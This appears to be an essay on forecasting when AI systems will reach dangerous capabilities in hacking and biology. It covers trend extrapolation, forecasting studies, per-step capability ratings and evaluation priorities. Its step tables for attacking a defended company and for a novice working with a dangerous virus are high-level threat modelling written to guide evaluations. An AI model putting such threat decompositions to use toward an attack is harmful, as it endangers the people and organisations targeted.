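Extending an early trend in a straight line can greatly underestimate later scores. If a model scores 2% and its odds of solving a problem double every three months, it will score about 57% after 18 months. Someone who saw the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and expected another two points every three months would predict only 14%.

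These errors affect predictions of order as well as timing. If two fields start at 2% and 30%, a forecaster who expects steady gains in percentage points will place the field at 2% much too late.

### Steinhardt's three conditions

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast what a large language model would be able to do in 2030. He preferred to measure how fast models had been improving, extend the trend, and then consider what might speed it up or slow it down. He thought people too often look at current models and add whatever improvement feels reasonable.

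He predicted that such a model would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He expected physical skill to come later, because data from the physical world costs more and evolution has made people better at physical tasks. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general model could assemble a detailed model car on its own.

Steinhardt also set out three conditions for the tasks that AI would change most:

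1. They use skills at which the model is strong compared with people.
2. Any new data they need from the outside world is quick and easy to collect.
3. They can be split in advance into parts that the model does reliably, or they have clear, automatic feedback to keep it on course.

Mathematics meets all three conditions. Hacking mostly does, because a model can practise on copies of public software and usually check whether an attack worked. Laboratory biology fails the second condition, since growing cells takes days however fast the model runs.

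His order has held up well so far, but some of his dates were too cautious. He gave only even odds that the 2030 model would beat the median mathematician at a good university department on five randomly chosen theorems. He also guessed that it would do several days' worth of human work before needing outside help, but by spring 2026 Greenblatt was estimating a 50% time horizon of at least a month on software tasks that are easy to check.

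It is too early to score the hacking forecast because nobody has shown that AI beats experts against a defended network. Steinhardt also expected people to keep choosing the direction of machine-learning research while models ran the experiments. The evidence is mixed. Models now choose some experiments more efficiently than experts do, but they haven't matched a good human invention.

He was right to worry about persuasion, since general models overtook expert persuaders in 2025, but perhaps for the wrong reason. He thought a model might learn to manipulate people by talking to millions of them at once, gaining more experience in an hour than a person does in a lifetime. Training on text seems to have given the models most of the skill they needed.

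This points to a weakness in his first condition. A forecaster who already knows where models will be strong compared with people has answered much of the question, so the condition is useful only if forecasters can estimate that strength in advance.

### Biology forecasts that were wrong in both directions

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to predict when AI would reach various capabilities. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025.

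The institute then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with the share of novices who completed the three core tasks:

| | With the internet only | With AI as well |
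|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The small size of the trial can't explain the error. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a result as low as four people in 77 would occur only about once in a million trials.

The two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated the gap between AI answering questions about laboratory work and AI helping someone do it. They expected the first ability too late and the second too early. The studies used different panels and questions, so the two errors may not have the same cause.

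The virologists made the worst forecasts, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, because they also greatly overestimated the internet-only group. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups of forecasters is noisy.

After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect the difference between these two rates.

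### Finding the slowest necessary step

A forecaster can break a threat into steps instead of treating "biology" or "hacking" as a single skill. If every step is necessary, the whole capability arrives only when AI is good enough at all of them. If several routes lead to the same harm, the capability arrives as soon as AI can complete one of them.

How good an AI has to be depends on the threat and on who is using the AI, and it doesn't have to be better than an expert. An expert attacker can do the steps that AI can't, so the slowest step for a novice may not matter to an expert.

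The forecaster then rates each step on four things:

- Stored examples: are there many records of people doing the step well, including what they did along the way?
- Checking: how much does it cost, and how long does it take, to find out whether an attempt worked?
- Prior knowledge: how often do current models succeed without special training?
- The human bar: how good are people at the step, and how much of that skill does the threat require?

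A strength in one rating can make up for a weakness in another, so adding them up would be a mistake. Persuasion has noisy feedback but many recorded examples, and AI mastered it early. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples but could check the results of millions of games, and it surpassed every human player. Household chores and laboratory work have few detailed records, and practice is slow or costly. AI is still weak at both. These cases suggest that progress on a step will be slow mainly when it lacks both examples and easy ways to check results. This rule is based on known results, so it needs testing on new ones.

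Here is how the method might apply to an attack on a well-defended company. The ratings are rough judgements for illustration.

| Step | Stored examples | Checking | Current models | Human bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in software | Many | Minutes, on a copy | Often succeed | Experts are good but slow |
| Write a program that exploits it | Many | Minutes, on a copy | Often succeed | Experts are good but slow |
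| Move through the network without being stopped | Few complete records | Slow, and defenders may hide what they know | Succeed in simulations without live defenders | Skilled teams adapt to defenders |

The third step is probably the slowest, so this attack would arrive later than we would predict from scores on finding flaws. But an attacker who doesn't need to hit this particular company can choose a victim that hasn't fixed old flaws and isn't watching its network. Doing so skips the first step and makes the third much easier. This fits what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw in autumn 2026, when AI-assisted attacks rose sharply without using new weaknesses.

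The biology illustration assumes a novice who relies on AI for help with a dangerous virus:

| Step | Stored examples | Checking | Current models | Human bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand published research | Many | Immediate, with an answer key | Beat most virologists on one test | Experts know only part of the field |
| Carry out the laboratory work | Some videos, but little written detail on technique | Days or weeks | Did not clearly help novices in mid-2025 | Years of practice |

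Laboratory work is the slower of the two. The novice also has to get the materials, which depends less on AI than on whether suppliers check their customers. In the first of two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI companies and gene-synthesis suppliers also had strong safeguards. Governments can therefore deliberately slow one step, even if AI gets better at all the others.

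The method is also easy to misuse when the dates are uncertain. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is only 12.5%, so the most likely date for the whole capability is later than for any one step. If progress on all three depends on the same thing, they may arrive together, and the chance could be close to 50%.

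### Following the trend in each field

One alternative is to ignore the reasons and extend the trend in each field. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks in one field and half-hour tasks in another, and that a threat requires 32-hour tasks. If the time horizon in the first field doubles every four months, it will reach 32 hours in a year. If the time horizon in the second doubles every six months, it will take three years.

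Trends give dates, which ratings of individual steps can't. They would also have improved many of the forecasts about mathematics and coding. But small changes in speed make a big difference. If the second field began doubling every two months, it would catch up with the first in exactly a year.

Forecasting is harder when a skill shows no trend until shortly before AI becomes useful at it. Models couldn't write working code until about 2021, and by 2025 they could do so on their own. A test gives no warning of such a change while every model scores zero, and it can't show further progress once every model passes.

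A trend in test scores also applies only to what the test measures. AI passed experts on written virology questions in 2025, but those scores revealed little about how novices would perform in a laboratory. Breaking the threat into steps would have shown that laboratory work needed a separate test.

### One factor behind most scores

Another alternative is that a single general ability drives most of AI's progress. If so, AI might pass experts at many things within a short time, and the order would matter less.

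Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number can describe a model. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and each benchmark also has a slope α, which is high if its problems are all about equally hard. The predicted score is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = α × (C − D).

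The formula predicts that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty will score 50%. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year.

This is good evidence that scores tend to rise together, but it doesn't show that one ability causes them all. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two skills would look related across several years of models. Comparing models from the same period is more informative, and it reveals some differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They call the single number a simplification.

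The benchmarks also leave out much of what matters for dangerous capabilities. Most are tests that a computer can score, so the formula can't show whether the same ability predicts how well an AI helps with hands-on laboratory work or succeeds against human defenders.

Even if the formula were exactly right, AI could pass experts at different times on equally difficult tests, simply because experts score higher on one than the other. For example, two tests might have the same difficulty for AI, D, and a slope of 2. If experts score 50% on the first, AI matches them when its capability, C, equals D. If they score 88% on the second, AI needs about one more unit of capability to match them, which takes 1.8 years at 0.55 units a year.

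If capability rose twice as fast, the same gap would last 11 months. A general factor therefore makes the order less important mainly when progress is fast or the thresholds are close together. It also makes the last few steps of a threat more likely to arrive at about the same time.

### Which tests to build first

If the slowest step determines when a threat arrives, evaluators should test that step first. They could test hacking on networks that people are defending, and biology through trials with novices in real laboratories, using harmless materials. More multiple-choice tests would add little, because models have already outscored experts on some of them.

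To follow trends, evaluators would need tasks that range from very easy to far too hard for current models, and would have to give the same tasks to each new generation of models. Partial credit would help because it can show progress before a model completes any task.

If a general factor mostly determines AI capabilities, building tests one at a time in the expected order would be risky. Evaluators should instead prepare a basic test for every serious threat and measure how human experts perform on each, so that all the tests are ready to run when general capability jumps. They could use a cheap general benchmark to detect the jump.

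The slow steps seem the best place to start on a limited budget. Cheap general tests already exist, but trials with human defenders or laboratory novices take months to organise and have few substitutes. The main risk is choosing the wrong step, so evaluators should write down their ratings before testing and compare them with the results.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be a good first check. The forecasters predicted a 7% success rate in 2026, or about five people in a group of 75. If 19 people succeeded instead, and the internet-only group did no better than before, general progress would have overcome poor records and slow feedback much sooner than expected from the ratings.
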